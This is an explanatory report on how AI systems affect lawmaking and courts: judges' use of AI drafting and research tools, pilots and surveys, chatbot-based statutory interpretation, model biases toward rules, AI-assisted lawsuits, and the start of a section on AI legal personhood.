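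The Political Reform Act doesn't cover lobbying of local agencies, which probably include the air-quality district. California's bot law covers deception meant to sell something or influence a vote in an election, not deception meant to influence a regulator's board. If someone forged emails to the board in 2025, other laws against false documents or identity theft might apply. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that campaigners had asked prosecutors to investigate, but that it was unclear who had paid for the email campaign or whether it had broken any law.

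Enforcement has been rare even where the rules are clear. State records show only one penalty for this kind of deception under the Political Reform Act, a $2,000 fine in 2012 for a message on behalf of a coalition that did not exist. The elections committee's staff knew of no widespread problem in California. That may be why penalties are rare, but they would also be rare if fake letters were going undetected.

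An AI agent that signs letters as itself does not impersonate anyone. A California agency does not have to treat the agent as a member of the public, but a member of Congress may read its letter and adopt the attached amendment, which Congress may then pass into law. Nobody has to disclose the contact unless one of the client's employees or hired lobbyists meets the 20% test.

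## AI tools in judges' work

Judges can use AI systems for any part of applying the law, from summarizing the case file to deciding who wins. A judge who delegates more of this work sees less of the evidence and argument behind the result.

Suppose the data-theft law exempts companies with fewer than 50 "workers", and the regulator has fined the delivery company for not reporting the data theft. The company argues in court that its couriers don't count as workers because they may send substitutes.

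### From summary to decision

An AI system might start by summarising the 600 pages the two sides have filed. The judge can look up any page the summary cites, so she can catch a false statement fairly easily. She is less likely to notice if the summary leaves out how rarely the couriers send substitutes. But the regulator's lawyers will probably mention it, which is more help than a legislator gets with an obscure clause.

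In legal research, a judge can check that each case the system found exists and supports the point, but it is much harder to check what the system missed. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, describe asking Claude Fable 5 whether a White House environmental office had properly answered objections to its repeal of some regulations. In 18 minutes the agent worked through more than 500,000 words of public comments and wrote a memo with citations. But there were 88,800 comments, and a judge who saw only the memo would not know that the agent had retrieved only the top ten results of each search.

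Human researchers miss things too. In a 43-page appendix to a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed federal officials whom the president could not freely dismiss. A Stanford system called STARA took under an hour to find 93% of the offices on his list, plus at least eight more that plausibly belonged there. One of the additions was the head of a housing agency, whose protection from dismissal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later. Breyer's staff presumably spent days on their survey, and most judges could not spare the time.

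A judge can also use a model to test the arguments before a hearing. Ho and Martin had one write questions that a federal appeals court might ask, and an audience at a judicial conference couldn't agree which of two questions came from a human. However, the model's questions covered each issue about as much as the lawyers' briefs did, whereas judges often ask about what the lawyers avoided. When the model played an advocate and was asked a question that misdescribed an earlier ruling, its answer relied on the mistake. The judge still chooses what to ask and hears the lawyers answer, so a bad question does limited harm.

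Drafting gives the system more influence, though how much depends on whether the judge decides the case before she reads the draft. If she has already decided that the couriers are workers, she can check the draft against her own reasons. If she hasn't decided, the draft is also a recommendation, because it has to favor one side, and checking it properly requires much of the work that the system was supposed to save her.

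A judge who only signs what an AI system has decided doesn't check the decision. The losing side can appeal but may have no other remedy. A US federal court held that a judge accused of outsourcing an entire ruling to AI was immune from suit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.

### What US federal judges report

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

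Most of them used AI for the earlier tasks. Of the 110 who answered a question about this, 33 used it for legal research and 17 to review documents. Five used it to inform decisions, three to edit documents filed in cases and two to draft them. Two judges ticked "make decisions", though the survey had no question about what kind of decisions they meant.

These answers may understate AI use in judges' chambers. Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and a few said they didn't know about their staff's use. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use, and a fifth banned it. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work, although in an earlier answer they had reported using a particular AI tool at least occasionally.

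The low response rate is a bigger problem. Daniel Linna, who co-led the survey, argues in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that a random sample is a good foundation for estimates about all federal judges. Random selection keeps the researchers from picking AI enthusiasts, but enthusiasts may still have been more likely to reply. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used AI at work, the share of the sample that had would be 14%. If all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't show how far the true share is from 60%. The survey is weakest on appeals judges, whose rulings bind other courts, because only six replied.

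### A pilot in Los Angeles and two faulty orders

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot of Learned Hand under a contract worth about $314,000. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into what the company calls an AI clerk. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026).

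The court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract allows live cases. Old motions are a good test of accuracy because the court can compare the tool's draft with a ruling that a judge reached unaided, but they can't show whether the draft would have changed the judge's mind. The court holds the tool to the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. A draft could meet all these standards and still lead a judge to an outcome she would not have chosen alone.

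The court's policy requires disclosure only if AI wrote the whole document. A judge who rewrites one paragraph of an AI draft therefore need not mention the AI, and the parties might never find out that it wrote the rest.

The contract also covers criminal motions to exclude evidence from a trial and motions from convicted people seeking relief. One judge told CalMatters that colleagues at a lunch had discussed using the tool to write tentative decisions on claims that racial bias had tainted a conviction. The court and the company say they have no plans to do this, though the contract would permit it. Riverside County, which has a smaller pilot agreement, suggested that any criminal work should focus on cases with the largest paper records, including death penalty petitions. Summaries save the most time in these cases, but judges are also least able to check them against the full record.

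Shlomo Klapper, founder of the company Learned Hand, argues that machines have an advantage over human judges because people can test them for bias. He has a point, since nobody can have the same judge decide a thousand versions of a case that differ only in the defendant's race. But the company had not published its test results when CalMatters reported on the pilot.

Two federal judges have signed orders containing AI errors. In October 2025, Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey admitted that their staff had used AI to draft the orders. The orders misquoted state law, referred to people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. One order also described motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them.

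Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" (Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025)). In the other case, an intern had used AI, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Neither order had gone through its chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

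Neals has banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI. Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft, with printed copies of all the cases it cites. The copies will expose an invented case, but not a relevant one that the draft left out. The errors in the two orders were easy to spot because the parties knew what they had said. If a draft had quoted everyone correctly and relied on the weaker of two precedents, the losing party could have appealed, but the error would have looked like an ordinary mistake by the judge.

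### The experiment in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report an experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, in 118 courts. With the national judicial academy, they built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model, and cites them in footnotes the judge can open.

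The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures on using JudgeGPT for judicial work, including how to check its citations. The general course covered technology and law.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Logins per judge, relative to control | Prompts per judge, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | +56 | +212 |
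| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | +10 | +25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | | |

Access alone evidently did little to change how judges worked. Even with training, use did not keep growing. JudgeGPT's active users fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, perhaps because judges lost interest or moved to newer tools.

Court records cover districts rather than individual judges, so the researchers measured output by comparing districts with different shares of judges who had received access and targeted training in spring 2024. A district where 20% of judges had received both closed about 1,848 more cases that year than one where none had, a difference equal to 6.3% of the average district's total.

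This finding is less secure than the random assignment suggests, because a district's share of trained judges depended partly on how many had volunteered for the programme. The effect also seems too large for the tool alone. The average district has about 20 judges, so 20% is four, and each of the four would have had to close around 450 extra cases, nearly a third more than usual. They each sent JudgeGPT only about 200 prompts in roughly that time, which works out at more than two extra cases per prompt. The course itself may have helped, or trained judges may have passed on what they learned. The measure also needs checking, because a summary table in the paper gives the average share of trained judges as 1.68, and a share cannot exceed 1. However, the result held up in several statistical tests, including one that left out each region in turn.

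The researchers found no sign that quality fell. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell by less than 1%, though this counts only appeals within the trial courts, and it may take years to learn whether higher courts reverse more of the rulings. A GPT model also compared rulings that the same judge had written before and after the experiment began, and rated the later ones better 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% of the time in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other, roughly seven times in ten. But the comparison used rulings from only 259 judges, and the evidence that JudgeGPT improved the rulings is statistically weak.

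About 55% of judges in the control group said they used AI systems in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, and a detector classified 15% of the text in their rulings as AI-generated. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect of adding a specialised tool and a course than of the difference between judging with and without AI.

Mehmood and colleagues also used a language model to classify what judges wanted from their chats. Nearly 60% of requests sought information about the law. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the answer and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive judgment by asking the chatbot to decide the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance. One judge described two brothers' quarrel over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Users had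 held about 135,000 conversations with JudgeGPT by May 2026, a fifth of which would be about 27,000.

Targeted training moved judges towards editing, summarising and other tasks where they had already decided what they wanted, and away from open-ended legal questions, where an invented answer is hard to catch. This is encouraging, but judges with targeted training sent about eight times as many prompts as those with general training. They could therefore have handed over more decisions in total, even if they did so in a smaller share of their prompts. The classification covers only judges' prompts, so it can't show how often they followed the answers.

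GPT-4 is now an old model, and The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* suggests that newer models would produce larger gains. Judges would probably also have fewer reasons to check the newer models' output.

### Whether a draft pulls the judge towards its answer

One of the Los Angeles judges feared that courts would treat the tool's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. This resembles what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant.

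In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 US federal magistrate judges how much to award an injured man. Some of the judges first ruled on a plainly hopeless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, and the others awarded $1,249,000. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had 52 German legal professionals roll loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine proposed nearly eight months on average, and those who rolled a three proposed about five.

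Neither experiment involved AI, and a draft ruling differs from a number because it gives reasons. Those reasons might make it more persuasive, but they also give the judge something definite to disagree with. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied a real recommendation system in about 1,900 criminal cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen half, the court received a computer-generated risk score and a recommendation on whether to release the defendant before trial. Overall, this made little difference to the decisions, a smaller effect than in the two experiments. But bail hearings are routine, and an experienced judge may already have a firm view of them. She is less likely to have a firm view on whether a courier who is allowed to send a substitute is a worker.

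An experiment would measure real authority more directly than asking judges how often they use AI. It would give judges the same case file with a draft for one side or the other, chosen at random. If 60% ruled for the delivery company after reading a draft in its favour, and 40% after reading one against it, the draft would have determined the outcome for at least 20% of them. A judge can protect herself from this influence by writing down her decision and main reasons before she opens the draft, though she then saves less time.

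### Could an AI system be the judge?

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that an AI system could in principle also hold a judge's formal authority. His argument concerns what people should do if such a system were good enough, and he did not predict that one ever would be.

Volokh's premise is that people should judge a worker by results, not by how the worker produces them. For example, the quality of a translation from French doesn't depend on who made it. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and several people do the same tasks, and experts rate the work without knowing who did what. Volokh considers the program an adequate substitute if it does at least as well as the average person.

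Volokh's next premise is that judges should be assessed by how persuasive their written opinions are. People already rate judges largely by how convincing their reasons are, because hard cases rarely have an answer that everyone accepts. On this view, a system that regularly beats human judges in blind opinion-writing contests is at least as good at judging as they are. If it is also secure against hacking and costs less, Volokh argues, people should accept it as a judge, even though no human judgment goes into its opinions.

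A contest between AI and human judges no longer seems far-fetched. Ho and Martin cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in about 75% of comparisons. Justice Elena Kagan said that Claude had done an "exceptional job" of analysing a difficult constitutional issue. But answering a professor's hypothetical is easier than judging, because the facts are already given, while a trial judge has to decide which witness to believe.

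Volokh's premise about persuasion is the most doubtful. Good lawyers can write a convincing opinion for either side, so persuasiveness alone doesn't show that the right side won. An opinion may also persuade because it leaves out an awkward fact. Volokh could reply that the experts should read the whole case file, and that human judges leave out awkward facts too. This answers the objection about omissions, but reading whole files would make the contest far more expensive. It also wouldn't rule out a system that has become better at pleasing experts without becoming better at law.

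Frank Pasquale, another American law professor, argues that results are not enough. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) is mostly about automating lawyers' work, such as contracts and compliance, but its central claim also applies to judges. Pasquale holds that due process and appeals depend on people explaining themselves to other people, and that a decision is legitimate only if a responsible person gives the reasons for it in ordinary language. On this view, the delivery company is entitled to a judge who can be held to her reasons, even if a machine would write a better opinion.

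Volokh could answer that responsibility doesn't have to rest with whoever writes the opinion. Officials would choose the system and could withdraw it, and a human court could hear appeals. Federal judges already have life tenure and broad immunity from lawsuits, so the losing side can do little to hold them responsible. He could also point to Pakistan, where trial courts had more than 1.8 million cases pending in 2024. Someone who has waited years for a ruling might prefer a sound one from a machine to none.

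Pasquale has a good response to the point about immunity, which is that a judge who can't be sued still lives under the law she applies and has a reputation to lose. A backlog is also a reason to appoint more judges, although a poor country may find software much cheaper. Their main disagreement is over what a court is for. A contest can in principle establish who should judge if a court's only purpose is to produce correct and well-reasoned rulings, but not if people are also owed an answer from someone who shares their obligations.

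Pasquale's principle also applies to tools that courts already use. A judge who signs an AI draft without reading it puts a responsible person's name on the ruling, but the reasoning is not hers. To satisfy the principle, she would have to understand the draft's reasoning well enough to defend it, and be willing to rule the other way if she couldn't.

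## How AI-assisted judging can change the law itself

A judge who rules that couriers are workers settles one company's fine, but her reasons can affect many later cases. A trial judge's reasons usually aren't binding, unlike an appeal court's, but other judges with the same problem often follow them. If she took those reasons from an AI system, the system has had a small part in making law.

Earlier rulings also shape what AI systems produce. Research tools such as JudgeGPT retrieve these rulings to answer judges' questions, and developers can train new base models on them. A judge can read the rulings a tool retrieves but can't see which ones influenced a model during training.

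### An invented test in three rounds

Self-employed people count towards the data-theft law's threshold of 50 workers if they do the work themselves. Suppose no statute or ruling sets a limit on how often a courier may send a substitute before he no longer counts towards the threshold.

The judge in the delivery company's case asks an AI system for a draft. The draft states that anyone who sends a substitute for fewer than one job in ten does the work himself. The law sets no such threshold, but the couriers send substitutes for only 3% of deliveries, so the result looks right to the judge and she signs it. The company pays the fine because an appeal would cost more.

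A year later, thieves steal customer data from a cleaning company with 20 employees and 100 self-employed cleaners, who send substitutes for 12% of jobs. Both sides' research tools retrieve the courier ruling as the closest match and summarise it as "the one-in-ten test". The regulator won its last case with this test, so its lawyers don't challenge it and instead argue that the true figure is 9%. The judge accepts 12% and rules that the cleaners aren't workers, so the company never had to report the theft. Other trial judges apply the test too.

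Then a dispute about a tutoring company reaches an appeal court. An AI-written memo correctly lists 14 trial rulings that have applied the test and none that has rejected it. The appeal court adopts the test as settled practice, which makes it binding on every court below. The next base models train on all 15 rulings and answer with the test when anyone asks what a worker is.

Every judge in this story acted lawfully and could have rejected the test. But no legislator chose the figure of one in ten, and no judge weighed it against an alternative. Without the test, the judge in the cleaners' case might have asked why the cleaners sent substitutes, since a cleaner who is ill and sends her sister is in a different position from one who runs her own small business.

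Law could grow like this long before AI. In 1886 the US Supreme Court's reporter wrote, in the summary printed above the opinion in a railway tax case, that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection covers companies. The Chief Justice had said so before the lawyers argued the case, but the opinion rested on other grounds. Later courts cited the case as if it had settled the point. An AI system can put the same sentence into drafts in many courts within a week, and the system that writes the appeal court's memo may share a base model with the one that invented the test.

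A model can also change the law without inventing anything, if it slightly favors one side. Suppose judges would split evenly on some question without AI, and AI drafts add two percentage points to the chance that the company wins. If judges ignored each other's rulings, companies would win 52% of the time. But if each judge gives weight w to the share of cases companies won in the previous round, and 1 − w to her own evenly balanced view, the share of company wins eventually settles at 0.5 + 0.02/(1 − w).

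| Weight on earlier rulings (w) | Company wins after three rounds | Company wins in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 53.5% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 54.9% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 55.4% | 70% |

A small lean in AI drafts grows more when judges follow precedent more closely, although it takes many rounds to reach its full size. A researcher would need thousands of cases to distinguish 52% from an even split, so people might not notice the lean at first. The calculation assumes that the drafts keep leaning the same way. If judges used unrelated systems whose errors pointed in different directions, most of the effect would cancel out, but systems built on the same base model tend to make the same errors.

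### Asking a chatbot what a word means

American judges often interpret a statute by asking what its words would mean to an ordinary reader. This approach, called textualism, now dominates the Supreme Court's statutory cases. It makes ordinary meaning partly a question of fact, and some judges have started asking chatbots that question.

The best-known judge to consult AI is Kevin Newsom, who sits on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an insurer refused to cover a landscaper whom a homeowner had sued over a ground-level trampoline. The policy covered "landscaping" without defining it. Scher (2026) recounts in *Beyond Words* that one dictionary required landscaping to be natural, which seemed to exclude paths and lights, and another required an aesthetic purpose, which seemed to exclude levelling a yard. Newsom asked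 ChatGPT "as a lark". Its definition included practical as well as aesthetic purposes, which matched his intuition.

Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him, a finding that would lengthen the robber's sentence. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase meant. The wording varied, but the definitions consistently included a requirement of bodily contact or a physical device. Newsom nevertheless agreed with his colleagues that holding the cashier at gunpoint was enough.

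The chatbots changed neither result. The court decided *Snell* on what the landscaper had told the insurer in his application, and Newsom wrote about the chatbots only in concurring opinions, which are not binding. But other judges can cite a concurrence, and his gave them a reason to try the method. He argued that models train on everything from novels to gossip and can therefore predict how ordinary people use words. By *Deleon*, he was recommending them only as a supplement to dictionaries and other established tools.

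Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had made a broader case for the method in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which is mainly about contracts. They argue that a model can find a term's ordinary meaning in context, measure how ambiguous it is, and fill gaps the parties left. They also argue that the method would be cheap and need not be perfect, as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. The last argument has some force, because judges can already choose whichever dictionary supports the result they want.

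Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, dispute that a chatbot's answers show how people use words. Its training text is not a fair sample of everyday language, and its developers did not optimise it to make correct statements about usage. Asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", it may well summarise what people have written about the word, including the dictionary definitions that Newsom found inadequate. Waldon and colleagues also show that small, possibly unintentional changes to a judge's question can reverse the answer.

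In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object that even a good answer isn't enough. Any person or computer can produce words that look like an interpretation, they argue, but something more has to make those words a legitimate reading of the law, and the method's supporters haven't explained what that is. The same objection could apply to dictionaries, which have no legal authority either, but a dictionary has the same entry for both sides, and its editors wrote the entry without knowing about the case.

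*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable the answers are. The study gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer to all nine versions. GPT-4, the strongest of the models, gave the same answer all nine times in five disputes, and at least eight times in 68. One of the nine versions asks whether the model disagrees that somebody is not covered, a double negative that would confuse many people too.

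The researchers also had answers to the same disputes from more than 1,300 people. GPT-4's answers predicted the majority's view at most 83% of the time, and the researchers had to use the human answers to set the cut-off between yes and no to reach that figure. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one dispute, an artist filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4's answer strongly favoured paying her claim, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered it.

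These models are old, and most had little of the later training that helps current models follow a question. Newer models may well give steadier answers that are closer to human opinion. But a lawyer could still try twenty phrasings and show the court the one that helped, and a judge could do the same without meaning to.

Whether a model labels a text ambiguous may matter more than how it defines a word. Textualist judges generally consider evidence of legislators' intent only if the text is ambiguous. Scher compared GPT-4 Turbo with a federal appeals court in eight cases, and they disagreed about ambiguity in four. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, a judge who wrongly accepted a model's answer that a text was clear might never read the legislature's debates, and the legislators would lose a chance to influence how she read their statute.

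Waldon and colleagues suggest that a judge could still use a chatbot to look for arguments she has missed. She would then weigh the arguments herself, rather than just accept or reject a single definition from the chatbot.

### Which way the models lean

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The defendant's character influenced the judges more than precedent did, while the reverse was true for GPT-4o and for law students in the same experiment. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, adds that GPT-4o still gave more weight to precedent when told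 to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about which state's law applied to a car accident that injured a passenger riding with a friend. The researchers varied the accident's location, how much sympathy the parties deserved, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule fixes the answer in advance, as a speed limit does, while a standard such as "drive reasonably" leaves more to judgement. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* The judges made some errors and followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, though that difference could be due to chance.

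Posner does not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes him asking in a lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, in which judges seldom admit that sympathy or common sense affected the result. His argument assumes that experienced judges depart from the rules for good reasons, but some of the judges in the second experiment simply got the law wrong.

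Jonathan Choi reached a much less favourable conclusion about the models' consistency in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He took five contract questions from Arbel and Hoffman and had each reworded 2,000 times. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the answers depended considerably on the wording, across models and training methods.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Posner and Saran's car accident case had a legally correct answer, while Choi's contracts were open to more than one reading. A model can be reliable on settled law but unreliable where the law gives no clear answer, and judges make new law mostly in cases of the second kind. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn that judges may rely more on AI in these cases because they are uncertain.

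Newer models have overtaken both GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the preference for rules appears in both, so better models may not lose it. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found the same rigidity in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the law. Humans, including judges, balanced the two. Asking the models to predict a judge's decision made them a little less rigid, which it did not do in Posner and Saran's first experiment. A developer could presumably train a model to be more flexible, but would then be choosing how much flexibility the law should have.

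The one-in-ten test turns a standard into a rule, and some evidence suggests that models also turn standards into rules. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people what was reasonable in 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Most models answered 24 hours nearly every time, while people's answers varied widely. On several questions the models also favoured the government or companies more than people did.

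| What is reasonable? | Median human answer | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Waiting for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Barring a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Existing law may explain part of the gap. A US statute generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, so the models could have been repeating a figure from their training data. That would still matter, because the question of what is reasonable is often meant to test whether an existing practice goes too far.

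If these leanings carried over into rulings, old precedents would become harder to overturn, flexible standards would turn into numerical rules, and fewer people would win by arguing that a strict reading was unfair to them. Kolt similarly expects that doctrine could become more centralised and brittle. Judges would lose some real authority, but legislators might gain some, because a court that sticks closely to a statute's text gives more effect to what the legislature enacted, provided that legislators and not a drafting system chose the text.

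The direction of legal change is less predictable on questions where models disagree. Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if the other side could receive full compensation. GPT-5 always advised breaking it, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases (*The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Vanderbilt Law School). The systems were giving business advice, not rulings, but a court that chose between these two on price could end up adopting the chosen system's attitude to breaking contracts.

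### Which cases reach the courts

Judges can rule only on the questions people bring them, and AI seems to be changing who sues. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. People without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases for nearly two decades, but the share had reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490, while the number with lawyers on both sides hardly changed.

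The growth came from plaintiffs, mostly in types of case where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure. Patent and securities cases barely changed. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. With a sample of 200, the true figure for early 2026 could plausibly be from 13% to 24%.

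Someone with a $600 dispute over a credit report could rarely afford a lawyer, so courts had few chances to interpret the rules that decide such disputes. If a chatbot makes it practical to sue, courts may interpret these rules more often. The chatbot may also suggest the legal theory. Thousands of people who describe similar grievances to similar models could end up making the same argument, and judges would hear other arguments less often. Shah and Levy raise the possibility that cases are becoming more alike, but they haven't yet tested it.

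Most of the new cases probably make little law. Among cases brought by people without lawyers that ended within six months, judges dismissed about 63%, the parties settled about 23%, and the plaintiffs won fewer than 1%. These proportions are close to those from before ChatGPT. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson found that complaints whose style suggested AI cited more legal authorities than other complaints by people without lawyers, but judges dismissed a larger share of them (61.1% against 53.6%). A weak case can still do lasting harm if it reaches an appeal court. If a plaintiff loses there because she argued a new question badly, the ruling may bind a later plaintiff who could have argued it well.

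Shah and Levy don't claim that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without access to compare against. The 18% includes complaints that lawyers wrote, and it is not an estimate of how many people without lawyers used AI. The study also doesn't examine whether judges' reasoning has changed.

It does show that judges have more to read. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers generated 158% more filings and orders per court in their first six months than before ChatGPT. The cases take no longer to finish, so judges may be spending less time on each document. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use more AI, or creating a lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. A person's chatbot would then write the complaint and the court's AI would help answer it, with less attention from both the person and the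 court's staff.

### Appeal, dissent and new legislation

Appeal courts usually decide questions of law afresh, so the delivery company could have asked one to reject the one-in-ten test. But its couriers sent substitutes for only 3% of deliveries, so it would probably have lost under any sensible test. It had no reason to pay for an argument that wouldn't change the result. An invented rule can enter the law most easily through a case like this, where it doesn't affect who wins.

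Appeals usually go to several judges, and any of them can dissent. A dissent has no legal force, but it shows later courts and legislators that the majority had a choice. It also goes into the databases that AI tools search, though a model that relies heavily on precedent may give it little weight. Three judges who relied on the same memo would be less likely to disagree.

A legislature can also overrule a court's reading of a statute by passing a new one, though it can't undo a ruling on what the Constitution means that way. In 2007 the US Supreme Court held that Lilly Ledbetter had waited too long to sue her employer for paying her less than men. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that Congress could correct the decision, and in January 2009 it did. Ledbetter's case had a sympathetic plaintiff, national publicity and a dissent that explained the problem. A test for how often cleaners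 may send substitutes would have none of these, and after 15 rulings a legislator who looked it up would have little reason to suspect that it began as a sentence in a draft.

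## Legal personhood and standing for AI systems

An AI system can write a bill or a court ruling, but it has no rights of its own. It can't own money, sue to overturn a statute or pay for a political advertisement. Legal personhood could give it some or all of these rights. Argentina's government wants to let AI systems run companies, while legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out AI personhood.

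### What makes a legal person

Something has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Adult humans have moral status, and they usually also have legal personhood, which carries rights and duties, and standing to bring their claims to court. The law often separates these three.

Companies have legal personhood without moral status. In 1602, the Dutch East India Company became one of the first modern companies to be a legal person, according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026). It could own ships and sue its debtors, though it had no feelings. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians to act in its name. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor and might well say it has moral status too, but the statute would work the same way if they didn't.

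Most people think that an elephant's suffering matters, but in 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to treat an elephant called Happy as a legal person who could challenge her confinement in the Bronx Zoo. An animal can have constitutional standing without being a legal person. In 2018 a US federal appeals court considered a copyright claim brought on behalf of Naruto, a macaque who had photographed himself with somebody's camera. The court held, reluctantly and because of an earlier ruling, that Naruto met the Constitution's requirements for standing, but he lost because the Copyright Act doesn't let animals sue. Conversely, a company is a legal person but has no standing to challenge a statute that doesn't harm it.

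Legislatures can also grant legal personhood in part. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) explains that the legal philosopher Visa Kurki compares personhood to ownership, which is a bundle of separate entitlements. A company can own land and sign contracts but can't marry or vote. Legislatures have often granted these entitlements one at a time. Unmarried women could own property in much of the United States long before they could vote. Many lost their property rights when they married, a rule that New York began to change in 1848.

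Brakel, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against AI risks, distinguishes between "thin" and "thick" legal personhood. Companies and rivers have thin personhood, which consists chiefly of the rights to own property, make contracts and go to court. Human citizens have thick personhood, which also includes the right to vote and free speech. The distinction is useful, but American companies don't fit it very well because they already have substantial free speech rights.

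Jessica Berg, a law professor whose theory Kalantry adopts, would recognise a nonhuman as a legal person if it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or if its personhood would benefit people. Companies qualify on the second ground because their personhood lets investors pool money and gives injured customers somebody to sue. If benefit to people is enough, an AI system could become a legal person without anyone settling whether it is conscious.

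### Lawful routes to personhood

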